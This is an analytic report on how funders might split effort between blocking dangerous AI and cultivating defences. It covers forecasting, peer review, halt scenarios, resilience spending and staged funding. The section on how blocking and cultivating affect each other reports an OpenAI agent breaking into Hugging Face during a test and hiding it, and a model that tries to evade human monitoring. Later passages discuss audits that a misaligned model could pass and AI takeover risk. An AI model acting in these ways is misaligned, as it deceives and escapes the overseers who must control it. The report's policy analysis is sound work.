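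If discoveries can overtake forecasts this quickly, it makes sense to keep some money uncommitted. Suppose a funder has $100 million and ten promising fields, and a surprise next year will make one of them far more promising than the rest. If the funder divides everything equally now, that field gets $10 million, but if it divides only half and holds back the rest, it can give that field $55 million in total. The other nine fields would get less in the meantime, though, and a surprise might not happen without that early money.

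### Asking an AI forecaster

AI systems can now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. The questions that matter for long shots are less ordinary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many forecasters expect AI to do well on subjects with plenty of data, such as sport and finance, and worse where data is scarce. Good Judgment has a reason to emphasise this because it sells human forecasts, but the record on mathematics is consistent with that expectation.

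AI forecasts are at least cheap. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040, which some philanthropists are trying to achieve. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7% chance. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, especially since all three could find the same articles, but a funder could check hundreds of projects this way.

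The same two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China that would slow down AI and use cryptography to verify what data centres were doing. Alexander, whose allies are working hard on such a treaty, admitted that these numbers alarmed him but decided that the question was too unusual for the systems to answer well. He may be right, though people can make the same objection to any forecast they dislike. The question is also so specific that an agreement relying on inspectors instead of cryptography wouldn't count.

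A funder needs to know how much a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty. A forecast that the treaty has a 2% chance doesn't show this, because the campaign might add all of those two percentage points or none of them. The funder would need two conditional forecasts, one with the campaign and one without it. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top humans.

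Better forecasters might help less than one would hope. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander considers a betting market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. He roughly estimates that the best possible AI would, on average, have given it between 54% and 62%. That improvement would be valuable to an investor, but a funder choosing between research programmes would still often be wrong.

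### Can reviewers pick the best research?

Most research funders rely on experts to score proposals. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, tested how well these scores predict results, using more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Better scores still predicted better results after Li and Agha accounted for each applicant's publications, past grants and institution.

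Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data in 2016, but looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because funders now reject most of the rest. Within that group, a grant's score predicted its productivity poorly.

Both findings can be true, because it is easier to tell a good proposal from a bad one than to rank the good ones. If the correlation between score and eventual value is 0.5 among all applicants, reviewers comparing two randomly chosen proposals pick the better one about 67% of the time. If a funder supports only the top-scoring fifth, the correlation within that group falls to about 0.26, and reviewers comparing two funded proposals are right only about 58% of the time.

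Reviewers also disagree with each other. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications in a realistic simulation of the usual review process, and found essentially no agreement about which were better. All the applications were fairly strong, so this is again evidence about ranking good proposals.

Peer review may disadvantage unusual ideas most. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers each score 15 medical proposals, assigned at random from about 150, and highly novel proposals received lower scores. Nobody tracked what became of the proposals, so the novel ones could really have been worse. But a reviewer who marks down novelty will tend to reject long shots. Citations are also an imperfect measure of success for work that most of a field isn't ready to use.

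Fang and Casadevall suggested a lottery among the proposals that reviewers consider good enough. A funder of alignment research could do something similar: after reviewers remove confused or dangerous projects, it could spread grants widely among the rest. Concentrating the money on the highest-scoring proposal makes sense only if its lead is large compared with the disagreement between reviewers.

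### Predicting which ideas will work

Predicting the result of one experiment might be easier than predicting the value of a whole grant. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took pairs of ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

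Ordinary language models did no better than chance either. But the researchers also trained a model on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a tool for searching papers. That model was right 64.4% of the time on the questions the experts answered, 77% on the full test, and 63.6% on unpublished ideas.

A judge who picks the better of two ideas 64% of the time is useful for deciding what to try first, but relying on that judge to discard ideas is risky. If eight ideas compete in a knockout tournament, the best one has to win three times, so its chance of surviving is 0.64³, or about 26%. That is about double the 12.5% chance from choosing at random, but the judge still discards the best idea about three times out of four. If experiments are cheap, a laboratory should try several of the eight.

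Language models did better than human experts in a neuroscience test by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024). The models and 171 experts saw two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. The models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the experts. But most published findings fit a pattern, and a model that has learned the pattern may be least helpful when a result breaks it, as breakthroughs often do.

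People's judgements of ideas on paper can also be a poor guide to how the ideas turn out. In a 2025 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a research idea written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers who saw only ideas had earlier rated the models' ideas as more novel than the experts'. After the work was done, scores fell significantly more for the models' ideas than for the experts'. A small trial is therefore worth paying for before a funder commits a large sum to a written plan.

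### What cost curves can do

The costs of established technologies are far more predictable. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on the price histories of 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the early part of a history and compared its predictions with the later part. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, as it has for solar panels. A version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

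Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of the price falls by the same average amount every year, plus or minus a random shock of typical size *K*. Ignoring any correlation between shocks, someone who estimates the trend from *m* years of data and forecasts *τ* years ahead should expect a typical error of

*K*√(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

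The *τ* term comes from future shocks accumulating, and the *τ*²/*m* term from misjudging the trend. Suppose the log price falls by 0.1 a year, *K* is 0.15, and there are 30 years of data. The central forecast is a 63% fall in price over ten years. The typical error is about 0.55, which gives roughly a two in three chance of a fall between 36% and 79%. That range is wide, but a funder can plan with it. When Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, the errors were about as large as it predicted.

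Experts who ignore these trends can do much worse. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections from major energy models of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have made a system 23% cheaper, while the actual rate made it 80% cheaper.

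The energy models underestimated clean technology, while the tournament's forecasters overestimated it. Solar panels were mass-produced, and their prices had fallen steadily for decades. Carbon capture had hardly any history, and the forecasters were asked how much of it companies would build, which depends on subsidies and permits as well as cost.

A cost curve can justify concentrating money on one product, as it did for solar panels. If far-UVC lamps turned out to follow such a curve, a large early order could make them affordable for ordinary offices sooner. No cost curve applies to a discovery that hasn't happened, since it has no price or production to extrapolate.

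### Finding things without aiming at them

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that aiming directly at an ambitious goal often makes it harder to reach. The steps that lead to a great discovery usually don't resemble it. Early computers used vacuum tubes, for example, but the people who developed vacuum tubes weren't trying to build a computer. Someone who funded only projects that looked like progress towards computing would have ignored their work.

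Their best evidence is an experiment with simulated robots in a maze. A program started with robots that moved at random, selected some of them, copied those with small changes, and repeated this many times. One version selected the robots that finished closest to the exit. The other, called novelty search, ignored the exit and selected those that finished in places where few earlier robots had been.

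The harder of two mazes had dead ends close to the exit. Aiming for the exit succeeded in only three of 40 attempts, because the program kept selecting robots pressed against a wall near the exit. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40. Once its robots had reached all the easy places, they could only reach new ones by getting better at navigating, and eventually one of them reached the exit.

The maze suits novelty search very well because it is small and enclosed, so a search that keeps finding new places must eventually reach most of them. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could reach new places just by wandering off into the empty space outside. Novelty search then rarely found the exit, and its success rate was not significantly better than that of the search that aimed for the exit. Research has far more ways to be new without being useful than any maze, and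 a failed attempt may take three years instead of a fraction of a second. Someone also has to decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley used a robot's final position, but ideas about alignment have no such obvious measure.

The historical examples suffer from survivorship bias, since aimless research that led nowhere is rarely written about. The Riemann proof is a more mixed case, because a direct attempt succeeded after other work had supplied the right starting point. Alpöge was aiming at the hypothesis, which was 167 years old, but he says that he and Claude combined two ideas from a much simpler setting, one of them new, and his timeline begins with a result in OpenAI's release of 6 October.

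Later methods, often called quality-diversity algorithms, avoid some of these problems by keeping the best solution found so far in each of many categories. A funder doing the same would support the strongest project in each of several very different approaches, even if one approach had all the top-scoring projects. The MIRI colleague who wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of directions suggested much the same thing, but he also wanted people to then concentrate on whichever did best. Stanley and Lehman would expect that final step to work only when the goal is already fairly close.

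### Cluelessness

A project can succeed and still have effects that nobody foresaw. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves asked whether this makes it impossible to know which actions are best. Helping a stranger across the road changes when the stranger gets home, which may slightly change when a couple conceives, and so which child is born. Over centuries, these effects could easily outweigh the help.

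Greaves argued that this simple kind of cluelessness needn't worry anyone. We have no more reason to expect a future tyrant from helping than from refusing to help, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is paying for bed nets that protect children from malaria, which may change the size of future populations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

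Suppose a project does 1 unit of good now and in the long run will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. If the chance that the long-run effect is good could reasonably be anything from 49% to 51%, the project's expected value is anywhere between −1 and +3. The immediate benefit therefore doesn't settle whether to go ahead.

Some people reply that a decision-maker should choose a best guess, such as 50.3%, and act on it. This always gives an answer, but the answer depends on a decimal place that nobody can defend. Others would ignore effects they can't estimate. This is convenient and sometimes unavoidable, but it treats the largest effects as if they were zero. Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that people who admit their probabilities are this vague may not even be able to say that an effective charity is better than an ordinary one.

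Another reply, which Greaves has discussed sympathetically, is to choose projects for their long-run effects. If a second project's effect is also plus or minus 100 but its chance of being good is between 53% and 60%, its expected value is between 6 and 20. It is better than the first under every estimate in the range. Preventing extinction might be like this, at least for someone confident that the future will be good on balance.

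That reply is easier to accept for the goal than for a particular way of pursuing it. Nearly everyone in AI safety wants to avoid a takeover, but they disagree about whether human feedback made one less likely by helping researchers or more likely by making AI popular. Blocking has the same problem, since export controls might make the leading country more careful or the other one more reckless. Cluelessness therefore doesn't favour blocking over cultivating. It is a reason to avoid large, irreversible bets of either kind and to prefer projects that people can monitor and stop, though these precautions only help with harm that shows up in time.

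### Are bad surprises easier to predict?

The survey that Epoch AI analysed also asked about risk. OpenAI rates its models' ability to help cause several kinds of catastrophe, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise during 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity risk rises from low to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
| Risk of the AI acting autonomously rises from low to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
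| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% chance | Yes |
| Best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill | 62% | 82% |
| Share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Three-quarters of these people put the chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction above 10%. Even so, they underestimated how much AI would help novices with biology and how good it would become at hacking, and they overestimated how much the public would worry. The ratings are a company's own judgement, so they measure danger only roughly, but these results give no sign that bad surprises are easier to foresee than good ones.

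A good surprise is often also a bad one. Faster progress gave defenders a tool for finding flaws, then gave attackers one a few months later. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who considers the Riemann proof a warning because methods that make AI good at anything people can test could also make it good at improving AI.

Forecasts of rare disasters are especially hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 100 independent disasters, and the true chance is 6%. On average, six will happen instead of two. But there is about a 28% chance that four or fewer will happen, which wouldn't be very surprising if the 2% estimates were right. Most real forecasters have answered far fewer than 100 such questions, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction if it comes true.

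Blocking bad outcomes has some advantages that don't depend on better foresight. Researchers can provoke many failures in advance by attacking their own systems, and screening DNA orders can stop an attacker whose identity and motive nobody guessed. However, a defender may have to anticipate every serious attack, while funders who miss 50 breakthroughs may still succeed by backing one.

Readiness helps with both. The Riemann proof, for example, was 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which computers can check every step, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers within a day. People had spent more than a decade building Lean and its library of mathematics without knowing which famous problem would be solved first, or when. Nobody has built an equivalent for alignment, so if someone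 announced a solution tomorrow, other researchers might need months or years to check it.

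## How should effort be divided between blocking and cultivating?

It is hard to decide how much effort to put into blocking and cultivating separately because the value of each depends on the other. Delaying a dangerous AI system by a year only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the year to prepare, and preparations that take two years may come too late if the system arrives in one.

### How each affects the other

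Blocking can provide time for repairs. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, its first partners got about five months to patch software before anyone could download a similar model. In a comparable step, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders*. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide what it had done. Outsiders can't tell how much time the slowdown provided. In early September OpenAI unveiled Astra, its most capable model up to then, and said that Astra sometimes tries to evade human monitoring.

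Cultivating can also reduce the need for blocking. The US government restricted the deployment of Claude Fable after its public release in 2026. This might not have happened if critical software had already been secure and experts had been able to patch new flaws quickly, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the IFP report that proposed the AI Verification Consortium. Nobody can test that claim, but it is plausible because a hacking tool is more dangerous when more systems are unpatched.

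Some restrictions keep useful tools from defenders. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that it is hard to restrict a harmful capability without also restricting its legitimate uses, because attackers and security companies need the same skill to find flaws. Because of Fable 5's classifiers, for example, a small water company that asks about a flaw in its own system may get its answer from an older, weaker model, unless it has arranged special access. OpenAI's cyberdefence programme tries to help such defenders by subsidising AI tools for water utilities, power grid operators, local governments and community banks.

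A promising long shot can also become an excuse to keep racing. OpenAI's Superalignment plan made it easier to believe that the company could safely go on building more capable systems, and it went on building them after it dissolved the team. The plan may have been sincere, but it reassured the public with a commitment that the company could easily drop. Hope for a future defence can also prevent an arms agreement, as it did at Reykjavik, where Reagan wouldn't confine research on his missile shield to the laboratory. One precaution is to give a long shot no credit until it succeeds. A developer would then need a working alignment method, not just a team trying to develop one, before building a more dangerous system.

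### Halt first

MIRI's researchers want governments to prepare to stop frontier AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them until they have good reason to think it is safe to resume.
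- In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
- Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation.
- In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

They rated each for four risks. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or institutions become permanent.

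| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgement of two people who favour a halt. The ratings cover how dangerous each scenario would be if it happened, but not how likely it is. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, and say it isn't a complete strategy because somebody still has to do the safety research, which could take decades. They want the off switch first partly because people who doubt that AI will escape control could still support it as protection against terrorism or other emergencies.

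*We need breadth first AI safety plans* interprets their report as showing that a halt depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. That is an advantage only if the conditions are reasonably likely. A plan that needs one condition with a 2% chance is worse than a plan that needs four independent conditions with a 50% chance each, since the chance of all four is about 6%.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed a slowdown with an end date. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Progress in AI's abilities stops almost completely around 2035, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, and people eventually hand control to AI systems that they are fairly sure have their interests at heart. According to Axios' *First look* (2026),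 the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The ten years of blocking are therefore meant to give people time for cultivating. Kokotajlo thinks the economy could double every year even during the slowdown, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### Build useful tools, or a tougher society

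Forethought suggests that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be speeding up helpful AI applications, and perhaps more than half should do so later. This suggestion relies on a comparison with what those people would otherwise do. Someone who makes safety research easier to automate may direct much more AI work than the one person's work they would contribute by doing the research directly. Many teams can also build different tools at once, whereas people in politics often compete for influence over a few important decisions. Forethought also warns that some tools could do harm. Software that helps groups coordinate could help a small clique take power, and software that makes threats believable could help people extort concessions.

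The right share also depends on what can wait. If AI will soon do a task cheaply, people who do it by hand now may be wasting their time, unless the result is needed before then.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand whatever AI does, is the most neglected defence and must become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning some models and restricting others won't be enough. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, as in resistance to self-driving cars. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* made a similar case in 2024, when much of the field was concentrating on finding dangerous capabilities and limiting access to them.

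Resilience is a convincing answer to many cyberattacks, but it may not work as well elsewhere. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on heavy investment in defence, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against.

### Choose what you won't regret, and plan for little support

Fist and Khan aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they looked for policies that would be worth having in either case. A policy had to meet five conditions:

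1. It restricts only AI development that could cause serious, irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It is cheap, or useful anyway, if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous.
4. It doesn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It doesn't create a regulator that people could easily misuse.

They found 23 such policies, including protection for whistleblowers, research on verification and an early-warning system for new pathogens. CFG, a European think tank, used a similar method in *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* and chose 20 policies that do well in all five of its scenarios.

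This is a good way to choose first steps, because people who disagree about the danger can support them. But it is biased towards mild measures. A worldwide halt would be very expensive if it turned out to be unnecessary, so it fails the third condition even if nothing else would work. The list also includes a controversial measure, tighter controls on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. These could lead China, which is already behind, to take more risks.

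Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, instead matches the plan to how much support it can get. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes four levels of support. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement. In Plan B, the US government is willing to act without one. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to give up some of its lead. In Plan D, a company's leaders mostly don't care, but a few of its employees are worried.

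Each plan calls for different work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises detailed but unfinished advice for the responsible company in Plan C, including which decisions should change if events turn out differently. *Ten people on the inside* considers a company with very little interest in safety and recommends developing low-budget precautions now. This is sensible because such precautions are useful under all four plans, while one that needs half of a company's computers is useless in Plan D.

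### What people are spending

Nobody seems to publish totals for blocking and cultivating, so the best available evidence is a list of large sums that overlap and represent different things.

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose | What the figure means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | About $41 million | Nearly all for community groups | Grants awarded |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | Grants close to final in 2026 |
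| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | $1 billion | Health, jobs, resilience and communities | Approved in eight months of 2026, partly paid |
| OpenAI Foundation, long term | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience | Pledge |
| OpenAI (the company) | $1 billion | Cyberdefence | Subsidised access, training and support |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million | Technical AI safety research | Planned size of one call for proposals |
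| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | £15 million | Alignment research | Initial size of a joint fund |
| ARIA | £59 million | Safeguarded AI | Total for a programme lasting several years |

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It held $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in rights to OpenAI's shares and other equity, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Hardly any of its giving that year went to resilience. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* shows that $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations.

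The foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year, and by December it had approved that much and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, puts the share for resilience at more than $130 million, with more to come. That is about 13% of the $1 billion and less than 0.1% of the foundation's assets. It also includes research on how AI affects young people, which is valuable but has little to do with preventing a catastrophe. The $25 billion covers disease research as well as resilience, and the foundation hasn't said how it will divide it.

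OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence isn't a cash grant, so its real cost depends on how the company prices its own products. The table also leaves out most of the cost of blocking, which doesn't take the form of grants. Companies lose sales when they refuse dangerous requests or delay releases, and governments pay officials to enforce export controls. The table therefore can't show whether the world spends more on blocking or cultivating. It does show that one foundation could soon provide a large part of the money for resilience. That foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so it has a financial reason to prefer resilience to a halt.

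Readers can also mistake proposed government spending for actual spending. IFP, a think tank, recommends that Congress give the American government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention invest $80 million a year in the pathogen early-warning system.

### The facts that divide the positions

Much of the disagreement about strategy comes from different estimates of how likely disaster is. If the chance of disaster is 60% and a halt would lower it to 20%, a campaign that makes a halt one percentage point more likely reduces the risk by 0.4 points. If the chance is 10% and a halt would lower it to 5%, the same campaign reduces the risk by only 0.05 points, and the medicine and wealth lost to a halt matter more. A resilience project that reduces the risk by 0.1 points in both cases does less than the campaign in the first case and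 more in the second, so two honest funders with different estimates could make opposite choices.

They may also disagree about how much time is left. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is probably a few years away. Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid progress, but see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended work such as research. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents wrote. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* adds that where safety is critical, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

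The hospital evidence is good evidence about hospitals, but an AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval or a doctor's trust to automate its own research. AI could therefore spread slowly through society while improving very fast inside a few companies. The rejected papers are more relevant, but METR's finding that research at Anthropic has sped up suggests that AI can make a difference without writing a good paper alone. Putting all effort into projects that need ten years would be unwise. Work that produces results within a year or so, such as patching software and writing emergency plans, deserves a larger share than it would if superintelligence were certainly far away.

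A pause has to be achievable, and it has to last. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a long pause would let unused computing power and forbidden software ideas accumulate. A single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week, and fear of this could tempt others to cheat first. By the 2030s, many more companies and countries would have the means to cheat. If the chance of disaster is 40% with no pause, 20% with a pause that holds and 60% with a pause that breaks down, a pause is worth trying only if it is more likely to hold than to break down.

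Limiting the number of chips would leave less hardware to fuel rapid AI progress, though it wouldn't remove the ideas that also drive it. The right length for a pause also depends on how quickly safety researchers can use the time. If most of the benefit comes in the first two years, a short pause would capture it and be less likely to collapse than a long one. If alignment needs decades, as Barnett and Scher think it might, a two-year pause would mostly delay the problem.

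Countries could gain some of that time without a treaty. Fist and colleagues estimate that American AI is about eight months ahead of Chinese AI, and that the lead could exceed two years. They propose tightening chip controls, protecting models from theft, making data centres easier to build, and stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. The last measure alone would add about seven months, according to an industry estimate. But American companies would have to use that lead to work on safety, and so far they have mostly raced each other.

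Finally, some good projects can't use much more money. If the roughly 50 people working on AI verification each cost $300,000 a year, a sudden grant of $130 million would cover the whole field's pay for nearly nine years. Most of it would have to go on recruiting people or buying test hardware. Organisations already know how to sequence pathogens, install air filters and pay people to check bug reports, so that work can absorb money much faster. A useful question for any applicant is what another $10 million would add to what the last $10 million bought.

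A funder who is unsure about all this doesn't need to pick a percentage for each strategy. Verification is a sensible place to start, because both a halt and a milder slowdown need it, and the lack of it is one reason both look unlikely. Repairing software and preparing for pandemics would also help in nearly every scenario. The remaining money can go to long shots, with the largest share for those that would still help if the funder's favourite forecast were wrong.

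### How to run a long shot

Paying in stages lets a funder try many more ideas. If a funder had $500 million and could choose among independent projects that each cost $50 million and had a 5% chance of success, funding ten outright would give about a 40% chance of at least one success. If the first $5 million of each project went to a pilot that exposed four-fifths of the failures, the average cost per project would fall to $15.8 million. The funder could then start about 31 projects, and the chance of at least one success would rise to about 80%. Even if the pilot results led the funder to drop a fifth of the projects that would have worked, the chance would still be about 73%.

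An advantage of prizes is that the funder pays only for success. Fist and colleagues recommend them for goals that can be stated precisely, such as inferring from a data centre's power use what kind of job it is running. Prizes suit alignment less well because nobody can yet write a test that only a real solution would pass. Teams without savings also can't afford to wait for a prize, so the proposal also includes a larger contest that gives the best teams hardware and a research budget in advance.

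A stopping condition has to be specific enough to bind developers who would rather continue. One plan on Anthropic's alignment blog is to audit a model during training and, if there are signs of misalignment, go back to an earlier version and try again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the plan is for developers to change course and explain as best they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable. This is better than no condition, but it doesn't set a maximum number of attempts, so a company in a close race can always decide to try once more.

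Repeated attempts are also dangerous. If a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing the audit, and a developer makes ten independent attempts that all produce misaligned models, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The developer should therefore fix the number of attempts beforehand and reserve some tests for the model that finally passes. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the release should decide whether the condition has been met.

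Independent bets need different assumptions and should also have different backers. IFP wants two American research agencies to run verification programmes alongside the proposed consortium, because one has expertise in national security and the other has links to scientists in many fields. These programmes might still succeed if the consortium fails. Ten projects that all depend on one foundation are less independent than they look, particularly if a fall in one company's share price could end them all.

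Checks for harm should continue after the project starts, because success can bring new dangers. A verification system that countries trust but cheaters can fool may be worse than none, because countries would watch each other less closely. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to try to break the proposed verifiable data centre. Other long shots should also be tested by people with the skill to find a serious problem and the authority to stop the work if they find one.
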